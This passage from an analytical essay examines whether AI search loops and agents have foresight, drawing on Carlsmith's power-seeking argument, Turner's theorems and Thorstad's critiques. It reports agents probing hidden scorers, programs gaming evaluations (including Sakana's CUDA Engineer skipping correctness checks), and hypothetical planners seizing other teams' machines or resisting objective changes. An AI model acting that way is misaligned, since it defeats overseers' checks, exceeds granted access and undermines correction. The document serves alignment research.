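The forecasts aren't good evidence that the system uses them to choose molecules. The instructions require the model to name a molecule, give the forecast, and then call the scorer immediately, so even a molecule that the model expects to do badly gets scored. In this version, only 39% of the proposed molecules were valid, and the invalid ones also used up the budget.

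The forecast could still help in other ways. The model may use the forecast's error to decide what to change next. Having to give numbers later may also lead the model to consider the consequences more carefully while it picks the molecule, which would be foresight that the written record doesn't show. An experimenter could compare this version with one that makes the model write something else of the same length, such as a description of the molecule's structure.

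Li and colleagues also report gains on other tasks, but those gains are harder to interpret. In one task, the system places 26 circles in a square without overlaps to maximize the sum of their radii. The full system reached 2.620, while the version without prediction reached 2.503. That version also lacked the training signal from forecast errors, so the comparison mixes the effect of making forecasts with the effect of learning from them.

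*MLE-World* (2026) describes a loop that uses predictions to choose among programs. In one variant, a language model writes four machine-learning programs, and a learned world model predicts what each would print if run. A judge, also a language model, compares the programs in pairs by their code and predicted output. After three comparisons, the loop has selected one program without running any of the four.

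### AgenticEvolve experiments before it submits

Peng and colleagues went further by letting the language model run experiments. Each of three agents edits a candidate program and writes its own test scripts within one long conversation. It can run up to ten scripts before submitting the candidate to the official scorer, whose test cases it can't see. In the scheduler loop's code, a conversation like this would replace the single request to the language model, and the scorer would stay the same.

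In one task, bin packing, items of sizes 20 to 100 arrive one at a time, and the program must put each into a bin of capacity 150 without moving it later. The starting rule, Best Fit, puts each item in the fullest bin that still has room for it. In one run, before its first submission, an agent simulated Best Fit on 400 sequences of its own and found that 58% of the wasted space was in bins with less than 20 units left, which is too little for any item.

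The agent then estimated $U(L)$, the space that a bin with $L$ units free would probably still have empty at the end. An item of size $s$ changes this from $U(L)$ to $U(L-s)$, so the new rule picks the bin with the highest value of

$$U(L) - U(L-s)$$

apart from a small term for breaking ties. Take an item of size 40 and two bins with 58 and 70 units free. Best Fit picks the first, which leaves a useless gap of 18. In the agent's final table of values, that choice is worth $9.85 - 15.1 = -5.25$, while the roomier bin is worth $9.25 - 7 = 2.25$. The new rule therefore picks the roomier bin and leaves 30 units that a later item can use.

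In its tenth script, the agent compared Best Fit, the new rule and a smoothed version of the new rule. On four fresh sets of sequences, the new rule used 5.4% to 5.7% more bins than a theoretical minimum, the smoothed version 5.8% to 6.0%, and Best Fit 6.3% to 6.6%. The agent submitted the new rule, and it scored 5.4% in the official scoring. This is close to a textbook case of foresight, because the agent used a simulator it had built to predict a result for each of several options, then submitted the one with the best prediction.

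Peng and colleagues compared AgenticEvolve with an otherwise identical version whose agents couldn't run scripts. They ran each version five times with each of three language models and gave both the same number of official tests.

| Task (lower is better) | With experiments | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Bin packing, excess bins | 3.4% to 4.5% | 5.5% to 6.3% |
| Workshop scheduling, lateness relative to a published rule | 0.82 to 0.85 | 0.93 to 0.98 |

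The ranges span the three models' averages. Five of the six differences were statistically significant, and the advantage carried over to new test cases. The comparison therefore isolates the effect of being able to run experiments much better than K-Search's results isolate the effect of its ranking.

Comparing agents with and without scripts doesn't isolate the effect of prediction, because the agents also used their scripts to tune numbers. In the bin-packing run, one script adjusted 13 values in the table until the simulated waste stopped falling. Agents without scripts lost both this tuning and the simulator, though they could still reason about what an edit would do.

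Cost is another confound, because experiments made a run several times as expensive. For the same money, AgenticEvolve still did better at bin packing, but on workshop scheduling the version without experiments was ahead at first. AgenticEvolve caught up only after spending about as much as a complete run without experiments, or more. Peng and colleagues didn't test whether the cheaper version would close the gap with more official tests.

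By contrast, the version with experiments did better on a separate task, finding the equation behind a set of data. It recovered 11 of 12 equations at a cost of \$6.54, while the version without experiments recovered 6 at a cost of \$12.12. But each version ran only once per equation, with a single language model, and the agents could test their ideas on the same data that the scorer used.

The equation task also provides weak evidence that agents were judging how the search was going. Of the 36 agents with access to experiments, 33 stopped on their own after 2 to 21 submissions, although they were allowed up to 333. Unlike the basic loop, they may have stopped because further gains looked unlikely, or they may just have had nothing left to do once an equation fitted the data almost perfectly.

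### When a loop's behaviour reaches the scorer

Peng and colleagues also checked whether agents had tried to get around the rules. In some runs, agents tried to reach the scorer or reconstruct its hidden data, but none succeeded in the runs behind the published results. In an earlier run, which they replaced, a candidate found training data it wasn't meant to have. That run used the version without experiments, so the behaviour doesn't depend on having test scripts.

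A successful exploit of a scorer is weaker evidence than it seems that the system has a model of the scorer. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* describes such exploits as a frequent failure in experiments with AlphaEvolve. One user found that a program had raised its score by changing what "length" meant for a list. The language model may have written that edit because it predicted how the scorer would measure the list. But the loop would have kept the edit whatever the reason for it, just as natural selection preserves a moth's camouflage without any model of a bird's eye. Knowing whether the trick appeared complete in one edit or grew out of small accidental gains would help show whether the language model made such a prediction.

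Failed attempts can be more revealing, because selection within the loop can't explain behaviour that never raised a score. If an agent looks for the scorer and finds nothing, the idea of looking must have come from the language model. The model may have represented the scorer as something it could reach and expected to benefit from reaching it, or it may have repeated a habit that earned reward during its original training, as a pseudoconsequentialist would. The audit can't distinguish these explanations, so it is suggestive evidence, but not proof, that the model represented the scorer.

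| System | Score | Course of the search | Scorer and computer | Outside world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian optimization, basic form | Yes | No | No | No |
| K-Search | Rough forecasts | Yes, in the ranking of plans | Not shown | Not shown |
| WMLLM | Yes, but perhaps not used to choose | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |
| AgenticEvolve | Yes, by simulation | Some signs | Some signs | Not shown |

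K-Search's forecasts about memory traffic concern a computer, but they are used only to estimate how fast a kernel will run. They don't include the possibility that the loop could alter the scoring process. None of the three systems has been shown to use a forecast about the people in charge to make a choice, which Carlsmith's strategic awareness would normally involve.

### Knowledge that a loop doesn't use

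The language models in these loops encode far more knowledge than the table shows. The one that writes kernels could probably generate an explanation of why companies cut budgets and what happens to a program when someone switches off the server. But foresight requires a prediction to cause a choice. If this knowledge never affects which candidates the loop writes, submits or keeps, it gives the loop no foresight about budgets or servers.

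Knowledge that a language model isn't using now could still affect the loop's choices later. For example, a log file that mentions tomorrow's shutdown might be enough to make the model's knowledge about shutdowns relevant. A loop that changes settings at random is safer in this respect, because no log file could lead it to take account of a shutdown. A safety inspector should therefore record what knowledge the model might bring to the loop's choices, and check again whenever someone changes the model's prompt or tools. This record shouldn't count as evidence that the loop already uses that knowledge to make choices.

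To get that evidence, an experimenter can change a forecast or a fact, keep all past scores the same, and watch what the loop does before a new score arrives. With AgenticEvolve, she could swap the results of two of the agent's simulations and see whether it submits the worse program. K-Search's code already guarantees that the priorities decide which plan comes next, so she could instead shuffle the priorities among the untried plans to test whether the language model's judgement is better than chance.

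*Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning* (2026) gives an agent forecasts from a world model and counts how often the agent then changes its action. Its system did better than an agent without a world model on simulated science tasks. On household tasks it tied in one setting and did worse in another, so forecasts can guide an agent's actions without improving its results.

The same method could test whether agents model the people in charge. The experimenter might tell some agents that a timer will end the run at noon, and others that an engineer will look at the results at noon and end the run if she isn't satisfied. Both groups have the same time left, so agents that model only the search would have no reason to behave differently. If the second group consistently saved its most presentable result for just before noon, its choices would depend on a prediction about the engineer,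 though this behavior might be as harmless as meeting a deadline.

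## Which property the argument for power-seeking uses

Carlsmith's argument has six steps, all set before 2070. First, it becomes feasible to build AI systems that plan, have strategic awareness, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power in today's world, such as hacking, persuasion or scientific research. Second, companies and governments have strong incentives to build them. Third, versions that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than versions that would but still look attractive enough to deploy. Fourth, some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and together cause perhaps a trillion dollars of damage. Fifth, this power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power to the systems. Sixth, that loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential. In April 2021 Carlsmith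 put the probability of the whole sequence at about 5%, and by May 2022 had raised it to more than 10%.

The two tests of agency matter most to the move from faulty objectives to power-seeking, which rests on instrumental convergence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a well-known statement of that thesis in 2012, which Thorstad (2026) quotes in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. Bostrom held that some intermediate goals would raise the chances of success for a wide range of final goals, and that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. (Thorstad disputes the "therefore".)

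Carlsmith's version is narrower. It covers only systems that have the capabilities listed above and whose misaligned behaviour sometimes comes from planning, with strategic awareness, in pursuit of faulty objectives. He calls behaviour misaligned if it is competent, unintended by the designers, and a result of the system's objectives. It is more like an employee stealing from the company than one giving a bad presentation. Carlsmith expects that, by default, such systems will also seek power in unintended ways on some inputs. Planning is therefore part of the thesis, and the remaining question is whether the argument uses a written objective anywhere else.

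### The argument step by step

The engineer could replace the scheduler loop with a planning scheduler, a program that predicts how the cluster, the other teams and the administrators will respond to its actions. It takes whichever actions it expects to finish the most jobs.

The argument starts with objectives that go wrong on some inputs. The engineer wanted more finished jobs on her own machines, but the planning scheduler aims only at more finished jobs. On most nights this makes no difference, but one night another team leaves its machines open to the whole network, and using them would finish more jobs. For an objective to go wrong like this, the system has to favour some outcomes over others, but the preference doesn't have to be a separate part of the system, and the system doesn't need foresight. A network with the fixed rule "move towards green" ends up in the wrong part of the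 maze without a written objective or any predictions.

The system also needs foresight, meaning that it plans with a world model. The planning scheduler has never used the other team's machines, so it has no past results showing that they help. It considers them because its model predicts what would happen if it used them.

The system's model must also cover power. Carlsmith says, roughly, that a system has strategic awareness if it plans with a model that it could use to predict, about as well as a human could, the effects of things such as having more computing power or trying to stop people from turning it off. Self-driving cars have foresight, but he doubts that their models are broad enough, so this step requires more than the foresight test does.

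The claim that power helps with most objectives is about the world, and it would be true even if no machine planned anything. Carlsmith, following Bostrom and Steve Omohundro, lists five things that tend to help: continuing to exist, keeping one's objectives unchanged, improving one's own thinking, developing technology and acquiring resources. He suggests thinking of power as having more options. Suppose an agent has a favourite among ten possible outcomes, and an observer knows nothing about its tastes. For the observer, the chance that the agent can reach its favourite is 30% if it can reach three of the outcomes, and 60% if it can reach six.

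In a game of hide-and-seek at OpenAI, two teams of AI players with opposite objectives learned to use the same resources. They played in a simulated space containing blocks and ramps. The hiders earned reward for staying out of sight and the seekers for seeing them, and neither team earned anything for touching the objects. The hiders still learned to block the entrances to their room, and the seekers learned to climb in with a ramp. The hiders then learned to take the ramp first and lock it away, though it mattered to them mainly because the seekers could use it. Carlsmith says it isn't clear how much planning to attribute to these players, and notes that nobody was trying to discourage them from taking the objects. So the game is good evidence that the same resources can serve opposed objectives, but weak evidence about why a system comes to seek them.

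Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but warns that the claim may not predict much. Without knowing an agent's final goals, an observer can't always tell which option gives it more power. For example, whether the planning scheduler would gain more from extra memory or extra processors depends on the jobs it is trying to finish. Tarsney thinks the claim predicts more for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. That makes sense, because a system that could take over the whole data centre wouldn't have to choose between memory and processors.

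If all of this holds, the system has an incentive to seek power and is in a position to notice it.

| Step in the argument | Explicit objective | Foresight |
|---|---|---|
| The system's objectives go wrong on some inputs | Not needed, but it must prefer some outcomes | Not needed |
| It plans with a world model | Not needed | Needed |
| The model represents what power would bring | Not needed | Needed, with a broad model |
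| Power helps with most objectives | Not needed | Not needed |
| It can recognise the incentive and act on it | Not needed | Needed |

Carlsmith also states that he doesn't assume an explicit objective. He doesn't require that a planner be usefully described as maximizing expected utility either. One of his aims was to restate the older worry about AI without relying on expected-utility models, which critics had attacked.

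He is more attached to planning. He accepts that someone could describe an AI catastrophe without mentioning agency or objectives, but they would have to explain why anyone should expect it. He thinks the argument is strongest when it assumes, explicitly or implicitly, that the systems will develop something like planning in pursuit of objectives.

### Removing one property at a time

A way to check the table is to start with the planning scheduler, which has both properties, and take one away.

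Suppose engineers replace the system with a neural network that makes the same predictions and choices, but nobody can find a component in it that scores outcomes. The network still predicts that taking the other team's machines would get more jobs finished, and still acts on such predictions. Every step of the argument therefore still applies, and the network has the same reason to take the machines. The engineers have lost something important, though, because they can no longer look up the objective and edit it.

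People make plans but have no readable objective. Carlsmith considers the objection that humans often don't seem hungry for power. He replies that most people would gain little by devoting themselves to starting a billion-dollar company, but would walk across the street to pick up a cheque for a billion dollars. How much power they seek depends on what they would have to give up, what they are able to do and which ethical limits they accept. They want the cheque, which is only a piece of paper, because they know what the money would let them do.

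Evolution may have given people a direct drive for status and control, because ancestors with that drive left more descendants. Ngo raised this point in 2020 and concluded that it is hard to tell how much of human power-seeking comes from reasoning about what power is for. Carlsmith replies to a similar objection that his argument rests on the usefulness of power, which would give a planner with faulty objectives a reason to seek it, and not on an inference from humans to machines. The human case is therefore best used only as evidence that a planner can see the use of money without having a written objective.

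The basic scheduler loop has a written objective but does no planning. More machines would raise the number of jobs it finishes per hour, but nothing in the loop outside the language model represents that fact. Carlsmith predicts that a system will seek power in a given situation only if three conditions hold: it would be planning there in pursuit of faulty objectives, seeking power would promote those objectives, and the models it plans with allow it to recognise this. The loop meets only the second condition.

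The difference is clearest for the second item on Bostrom's list, keeping one's objectives unchanged. When the engineer replaces the scoring line with one that rewards short waits, the loop does nothing to stop her. A planning scheduler that predicted the change would also predict fewer finished jobs afterwards, so it would have a reason to prevent the change, even if neither it nor anyone else knew where its objective was stored.

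Carlsmith also sketches a version of the argument without planning. If a system's behaviour promotes some outcome across a wide range of complex situations, we should expect it to do so in a new situation too. If seeking power would promote the outcome there, we should expect the system to seek power. He notes that this argument relies heavily on the assumption that the behaviour will carry over. The assumption is plausible if engineers have optimized the system in enough different situations, but weaker if they also selected against any power-seeking they observed. The planning version gives a reason for the behaviour to carry over, because a planner that can predict what its actions would do in a new situation can promote the outcome there without having encountered that situation before.

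### What the objective contributes

None of this makes objectives dispensable. Suppose the planning scheduler keeps its excellent world model but becomes indifferent between all outcomes, so that each has the same value $v$. The probabilities of the possible outcomes of any action add up to 1, so the choice rule for foresight gives

$$\sum_{o} P(o \mid s, a)\, v = v$$

for every action $a$. Taking the other team's machines is worth exactly as much as leaving them alone. However accurate its predictions are, they don't recommend anything.

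A preference also has to last long enough to justify the effort. Suppose the planning scheduler takes three hours to get more machines, and by then it prefers saving electricity to finishing jobs. The new machines would then hinder it. It might foresee this change and prepare for it, but only if it already cares about satisfying its later preference. For a plan that takes all night, the system needs either a preference that lasts all night or a series of preferences that the same resources would serve.

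The system's preferences matter too. Carlsmith describes two versions of his electrical grid system that plan strategically to send power only to town A but don't seek power for themselves. In the first, every plan that involves unintended power-seeking scores very low on the system's own criteria. In the second, such a plan might score well, but the system never considers it. Training might produce the second kind, since engineers would presumably penalise any power-seeking they noticed.

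Carlsmith is sceptical that the second kind would be reliable. The system would have a broad model of the world and an objective that power would promote, and would have to overlook the connection every time. Ben Garfinkel, another researcher, suggested to him that people are similar in rarely considering plans that involve murder, perhaps because their upbringing taught them not to. Carlsmith answers that murder usually wouldn't get people what they want, both because they think it is wrong and because of the other consequences for them. He expects people to consider murder much more often when it consistently serves their objectives, as it might for a sociopath in a violent and lawless place. His reply is plausible, but it is about people whose circumstances make murder useful, and it doesn't show how firmly training could keep a machine from considering a whole class of plans.

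A written objective would make some of this easier to check, because the engineer could look for a term that penalises using other people's machines. The line that counts finished jobs has no such term, and nothing else in it would discourage a planner from taking those machines.

A planner that sees some benefit in power may still have better reasons not to seek it. In 2025 Carlsmith wrote that some of his earlier work had been too vague about this in describing instrumental convergence, since whether a system seeks power depends on how all of its options and motivations compare.

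### Scale, coherence and time

Carlsmith considers Ngo's overall analysis from 2020 the most similar to his own. Ngo found the definition by Hubinger and colleagues promising but flawed. He wasn't sure what, if anything, a human brain represents explicitly, and he objected that the definition doesn't distinguish a process like gradient descent from a planner like a human. He instead proposed six traits of goal-directed agency, each a matter of degree. The examples in the last column apply these traits to the planning scheduler.

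| Trait | What it involves | What its absence might look like |
|---|---|---|
| Self-awareness | Understanding that one is part of the world and affects it | It models the cluster but not its own effect on it |
| Planning | Considering a wide range of courses of action, including long ones | It considers only changes to one setting |
| Consequentialism | Choosing between plans by the value of their outcomes | It follows a rulebook whatever it predicts |
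| Scale | Caring about effects that are far away or a long time off | It cares only about the next hour |
| Coherence | Being unified behind the plan it judges best | One part takes machines, and another switches them off to save electricity |
| Flexibility | Adapting the plan when circumstances change | It repeats a request that the administrators have refused |

Planning and consequentialism together come close to foresight, and self-awareness is part of strategic awareness. Neither test of agency covers scale or coherence, though either of those properties can determine whether a planner has a reason to seek power.

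Time is the easiest case to calculate. Suppose the planning scheduler finishes 1,000 jobs an hour. It could spend three hours getting hold of half as many machines again, finishing nothing in the meantime, and then finish 1,500 an hour. If it cares about the number of jobs finished in the next $T$ hours, the effort is worthwhile when

$$1500\,(T - 3) > 1000\,T$$

which means when $T$ is more than 9. A scheduler that cares about the next hour would finish nothing instead of 1,000 jobs, so it leaves the machines alone. One that cares about the next 24 hours would finish 31,500 jobs instead of 24,000, so it takes them. Both have an explicit objective, and both can have the same world model. A single number in the objective decides whether power is worth having.

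Carlsmith therefore thinks that building systems with short-term objectives might help. Such systems have less time to gain and use power, and less reason to accept a temporary disadvantage, such as behaving well until their operators trust them. But he warns that a time horizon that is safe for one system may not be safe for a more capable one. If the planning scheduler could get the same machines in one minute instead of three hours, the effort would be worthwhile for any $T$ above three minutes, so the one-hour objective would give it a reason to take them.

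Ngo also doubts that developers will stick to short-term objectives. People want machines to run factories and companies, which takes years, and training them on tasks with many steps seems likely to make them care about later results. He adds that the scale of a goal can grow after training. Humans evolved in small groups, and natural selection never favoured caring about what happens centuries from now, but some people today devote their lives to changing the whole world or the distant future. The hour written in the scheduler loop's scorer stays the same until someone edits it, but the length of the training tasks doesn't fix how far ahead a trained network's goals reach.

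However, large effects don't always require large goals. Ngo observes that humanity came to dominate the planet without anyone planning centuries ahead. Many people each extended their own influence a little, by making a slightly better tool or exploring slightly further. Many machines with modest goals could together do something similar, even if each one has a short time horizon.

Coherence is harder to judge when a system has many parts. Ngo thinks a group of AI systems could count as a goal-directed agent even if none of its members is very agentic, especially if they learned to cooperate during training. Competition among them would make the group less unified, but it might also teach each member to gain influence over the others. An inspector who examined the members one at a time could miss the goal of a cooperative group, or wrongly conclude that a competitive group is safe because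 it is divided.

### Why a record of past behaviour isn't enough

*Grokking the Intentional Stance* (jbkjr, 2021) defends a way to define agency that ignores both tests. It adopts the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that no observer-independent fact settles whether a system "really" is an agent. The useful question is how well an observer can predict the system by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. On this account, the engineer may call the planning scheduler an agent if "it wants more finished jobs" predicts its behaviour unusually well for such a simple description.

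Shah agreed with most of this as an account of how people use the word "agent", but argued in a comment that it can't support the case for AI risk. That case depends on a system doing something new after deployment that leads to human extinction. People usually explain the new behaviour by saying that the system will be an agent with the wrong goal. If "agent" only means that attributing goals has predicted the system well, the explanation is incomplete, because those predictions succeeded in observed situations, none of which involved human extinction. Shah wanted a further reason to expect the predictions to hold in the new situation, such as how the system works inside, a trend in the evidence, or the kinds of behaviour training tends to produce.

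Suppose the engineer has watched a scheduler for a month. She doesn't know how it works, but every change it made to its settings led to more finished jobs. She could say that it wants more finished jobs, or that it makes changes similar to ones that worked before. Both descriptions fit the whole month, and another month of ordinary nights wouldn't show which is right. But if another team leaves its machines open, the first description predicts that the scheduler will take them, while the second gives no particular reason to expect it.

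jbkjr replied that an observer can require a description to work in new situations as well as in old ones. To find such a description, though, she would want it to match the causes of the system's behaviour as closely as possible, which takes further assumptions about how the system thinks. jbkjr still wanted to keep Dennett's view as the basis of what "agent" means, and Shah agreed with the whole reply. So the two don't disagree about the point that matters here. A good record of prediction isn't enough to support a forecast of behaviour that nobody has seen, and the missing part has to come from somewhere else.

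If foresight means that a world model causes the system's choices, it can give us a reason to expect the system to find and take resources the first time they are available. An engineer can use an explicit objective to predict that the loop will go on selecting for finished jobs in a new situation, such as after she doubles the cluster's memory, but the objective gives her no reason to expect the loop to find and take another team's machines the first time it can.

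Shah's point also poses some difficulty for Carlsmith, who says he tried to define planning and strategic awareness so that the prediction about power-seeking would follow. With definitions that strong, it is unsurprising that planners with faulty objectives seek power when it would help them. It is harder to show that a particular machine plans in that sense in the situations that matter. Carlsmith, who credits Shah with pressing him on this problem, warns that people may use a weak notion of planning to classify a system and a strong one to predict what it will do. For example, a scheduler that compares four settings in a simulator plans in the weak sense, but this is no evidence that it would recognize that an administrator's password could be useful.

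### Dung's five dimensions

Dung doubts that one property could do all this work. He describes agency as a profile along five dimensions:

- goal-directedness, which is seeking some states and avoiding others;
- autonomy, or starting one's own activity and relying on what one has learned more than on what a designer built in;
- efficacy, or affecting the world without someone else's help;
- planning, or making connected decisions over a long period;
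- intentionality, or acting for reasons that one can reflect on.

A system can score high on one dimension and low on another, so there may be no single answer to which of two machines is "more of an agent". Agency requires some goal-directedness, because the other four dimensions have no systematic purpose without it. A robot that picks its movements at random might affect the world without any help, but Dung wouldn't call it an agent.

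He thinks at least four of the five properties affect how much risk a machine poses. A system without goals has no reason to seek power. One that can't plan far ahead probably couldn't gain enough power to disempower humanity. If a system waits for prompts or depends on people to carry out its suggestions, people can stop helping when they notice something wrong. He is unsure about intentionality, because a machine that reflects on its goals and revises them might be harder to predict, but some philosophers have argued that it might also be less inclined to seek power in dangerous ways.

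Dung's five dimensions divide foresight differently from the definitions used so far, splitting it between planning and goal-directedness. Choosing actions by the predicted value of their outcomes belongs to the higher level of goal-directedness. The planning dimension starts with a less demanding ability, a learned sensitivity to what an action makes possible later, which even a Q-learner with a table of stored values has. A system can therefore score above zero on Dung's planning dimension without the kind of planning that Carlsmith's argument requires.

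Autonomy and efficacy affect how well a system can act on an incentive to seek power, but the incentive can exist without them. Carlsmith counts some systems that only answer questions as planners, and Dung accepts that such a system could cause great harm by deceiving the people who rely on its answers. Dung also suggests that systems lacking autonomy and efficacy might find ways to get more of both. If a planner with strategic awareness could not act without a person's help, that would give it a reason to look for a way around that person.

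The scheduler loop has nearly the opposite profile. Once the engineer starts it, it runs all night without her. With an extra line that installs the best program automatically, it also changes a real cluster without anyone's approval. It could install a scheduler that crashes every machine, so Dung would be right to want a person watching it. But if the loop only measures its candidates, and its language model predicts nothing beyond the effects of an edit, Carlsmith's argument gives no reason to expect the loop to resist when the engineer switches it off the next morning.

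## Whether selection alone can produce power-seeking

The scheduler loop could be dangerous even if Carlsmith's argument gives no reason to fear it. Suppose a random edit makes one candidate send some of its jobs to another team's machines, which share a network with the test cluster. The candidate finishes 1,300 jobs in its hour, so the loop stores it and builds later schedulers from it. Nothing in the loop predicted that more machines would help. The loop kept the edit for the same reason it would keep a better rule for placing jobs.

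A process that only repeats what worked, as Arbital's pseudoconsequentialists do, can still favour whatever gains resources, which is a serious problem for the foresight test. This can happen even when nothing scores the results. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes experiments in which programs copy themselves inside a computer and nobody writes an objective for them. The programs compete for limited resources, such as the processor time they need to copy their code or the storage space to hold it. A program that gets more of these can leave more copies. The process has neither an explicit objective nor foresight, so an inspector who used both tests would flag nothing.

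### The theorem about optimal policies

Some mathematical results seem to make the problem worse. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) study decision problems with a fixed set of states, where the next state depends on the action taken and possibly on chance. A reward function gives each state a number, and a policy is optimal if no other policy collects more reward. They ask what optimal policies have in common across different reward functions.

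An agent is in a hallway with two doors. The left door shuts the agent off permanently. The right door leads to a junction, where the agent can enter room A or room B and stay there. Only the agent's long-run average reward counts, so only the final state matters. The three final states have rewards of 10, 5 and 0, which can be assigned in six ways.

| Off | Room A | Room B | Best door |
|---|---|---|---|
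| 10 | 5 | 0 | Left |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Left |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Right |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Right |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Right |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Right |

Staying on is best in four of the six arrangements, and this would be true of any three different numbers. With 99 rooms instead of two, being off would be best in only one arrangement in 100.

Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as how well an agent could do from there on average, over a range of reward functions:

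$$\text{POWER}(s) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}\big[V^*_R(s) - R(s)\big]$$

Here $V^*_R(s)$ is the most reward an agent can collect from state $s$ onwards, with later rewards discounted by $\gamma$. Subtracting $R(s)$ leaves out the reward for already being in $s$, and the fraction in front turns the total into an average per step. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that is off gets the reward of that one state, which is 1/2 on average. A patient agent at the junction can pick the better of two rooms, and the larger of two such numbers is 2/3 on average, so the junction has more power than the off state.

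These figures depend on which reward functions are averaged. For an agent that gets reward only for being off, the off state has the most power. Turner and colleagues therefore take any reward function, or any probability distribution over them, and consider every way of reassigning its rewards to the states. If swapping state labels can turn one set of final states into part of a larger set, then at least as many reassignments favour the larger set as favour the smaller. (The exact theorem adds a condition about overlap between the sets.) Since being off is usually a single state that the agent can't leave, most reward functions make it optimal to avoid being switched off.

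The result isn't true by definition. Turner and colleagues give an example in which one action leads to a state with more power (3/4 versus 2/3) but is optimal for only a third of reward functions. For most of the others, going through the more powerful state is a detour.

### The version for retargetable decision-makers

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the assumption of optimality, since real systems are rarely optimal. It considers any procedure that takes a setting, such as a reward function, and makes a choice. Suppose each setting that leads to outcome set A can be rearranged into $n$ different settings that lead to outcome set B, with no overlap between the rearrangements of different settings. Then at least $n$ times as many settings lead to B as to A. For example, Pac-Man can run into a ghost and die, or escape and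 eat either a cherry or an apple. Each arrangement of values that makes death best corresponds to two that make a fruit best.

The procedure doesn't need to weigh values. One of their examples takes a setting from 1 to 6 and sends Pac-Man into the ghost only if the setting is 1. The other five settings keep him alive, although the procedure contains no objective and predicts nothing. A procedure that picks the ghost at every setting doesn't meet the condition.

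Turner and Tadepalli explicitly treat retargetability as a property of the training process and power-seeking as a property of the trained policy. Both papers concern which policies get chosen and assume nothing about how a chosen policy computes its actions, whether by planning, by habit or by looking them up in a table. In these papers, a policy "seeks power" if its actions lead to states with high power. This is a weaker requirement than Carlsmith's, which is an active effort to gain or keep power.

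This gives the explicit-objective test some unexpected support. An engineer can turn the scheduler loop to a new objective by editing one line, so an inspector who looks for such a line is checking for something close to the theorem's condition. But the theorem also requires that changing the setting can change the outcome, which depends on what the process can find. DQN, an early method for training neural networks by reinforcement, never got out of the first room in the video game Montezuma's Revenge, so, as Turner and Tadepalli point out, rewards in the other rooms could not affect what it learned. They expect more capable training methods to explore more and therefore to be more retargetable.

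### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, argues that the case for catastrophe requires many kinds of agent to pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently, and that the theorems don't establish this. He says that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. He accepts that Turner and colleagues have results about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, but notes that they present the further step to gathering resources at other agents' expense only as a conjecture.

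He also objects to counting every arrangement of rewards equally, since designers don't assign rewards at random. A person who meets an old lady could help her, insult her, mug her or murder her. Most ways of reassigning the moral values of these acts would favour something other than helping, but this is little evidence of what a decent person will do. Turner and colleagues acknowledge part of this objection, noting that designers usually try to specify a good reward function.

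In one objection, Thorstad replaces the single off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can move around in but never leave. With 98 such states and the two rooms, the best final state would be in Dreamland in 98% of arrangements, so the same kind of counting now predicts that most agents will end up there. Defenders of the theorem could reply that a sophisticated agent would see that these states are much alike and value them similarly. But that reply gives up counting states, which their argument about the off state also depends on. If they accept the prediction instead, it follows that engineers could easily make agents harmless by adding a Dreamland.

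This does not count as good news about the scheduler loop, because the engineer did not choose the scorer at random from all possible scorers.

The objective gives 0 to every state in which the machines are off, however many such states there are, and usually gives more to states with more machines. Dreamland undermines a prediction about an unknown objective, but when the objective is known, anyone can tell from it what selection will favor.

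Two of Thorstad's other objections also apply differently to a search loop. He objects that the theorems consider agents without moral understanding or motivation. That is fair for a superintelligent machine, but the basic loop has no moral motivation, and it will keep a scheduler that takes other people's machines unless the scorer penalises it. He also objects that the theorems treat agents as clever enough to disempower humanity but simple enough to fit a basic model of reinforcement learning. The scheduler loop is that simple, so it is hard to see how it could find a strategy that requires much cleverness.

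### Hide-and-seek

OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents found fairly clever strategies through reward and practice. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained them with proximal policy optimization, a model-free method that makes actions more likely if they turned out better than expected. Each game lasted 240 steps, and for the first 96 the seekers couldn't move and neither side received a reward.

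The hiders took about 25 million games to learn to build shelters. The seekers took another 75 million to learn to climb in with ramps, and the hiders took 10 million more to learn to lock the ramps away. Baker and colleagues expected this to be the last stage. But after 380 million games in total, the seekers had learned to use a locked ramp to climb onto a box and ride it to the shelter, which a quirk of the simulated physics allowed. The hiders responded by locking every box before they built anything.

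Locking a ramp during the first 96 steps brought no immediate reward. It led to reward later in the same game, and the training method credited the earlier action for it. So model-free training can produce control over useful objects even when the reward for it is delayed.

The trained players may still have had some foresight, but their training looks much more like trial and error than planning. The hiders needed about 10 million games to learn how to counter the ramps, whereas a planner that understood what ramps were for could have locked them away in the first game. Everything the players learned to control was also within reach from the start and useful before the game ended.

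### Exploited scorers

Evolutionary search has long found ways to score well that researchers didn't want. Lehman and colleagues chose 32 anecdotes from 90 that researchers submitted. In one group, the objective the researcher wrote down differed from what the researcher meant. In another, the search exploited bugs that nobody knew about. They compare such results to stories about a genie who grants exactly what someone asked for. They also point out that evolution has no foresight, so exploits like these don't require it. Because Lehman and colleagues chose the best stories, the collection can't show how often this happens.

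A more recent case comes from Sakana AI, which in February 2025 announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that used a language model and evolutionary search to write GPU kernels. The company claimed speed-ups of 10 to 100 times. The newsletter Import AI (2025) reported that a Twitter user had examined some of the kernels and found that the system was exploiting a flaw in the evaluation code that let it avoid the correctness check in a number of cases. Sakana AI confirmed this in a statement included in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025). The company added that the system could find other exploits too, and said it had since made its evaluation more robust.

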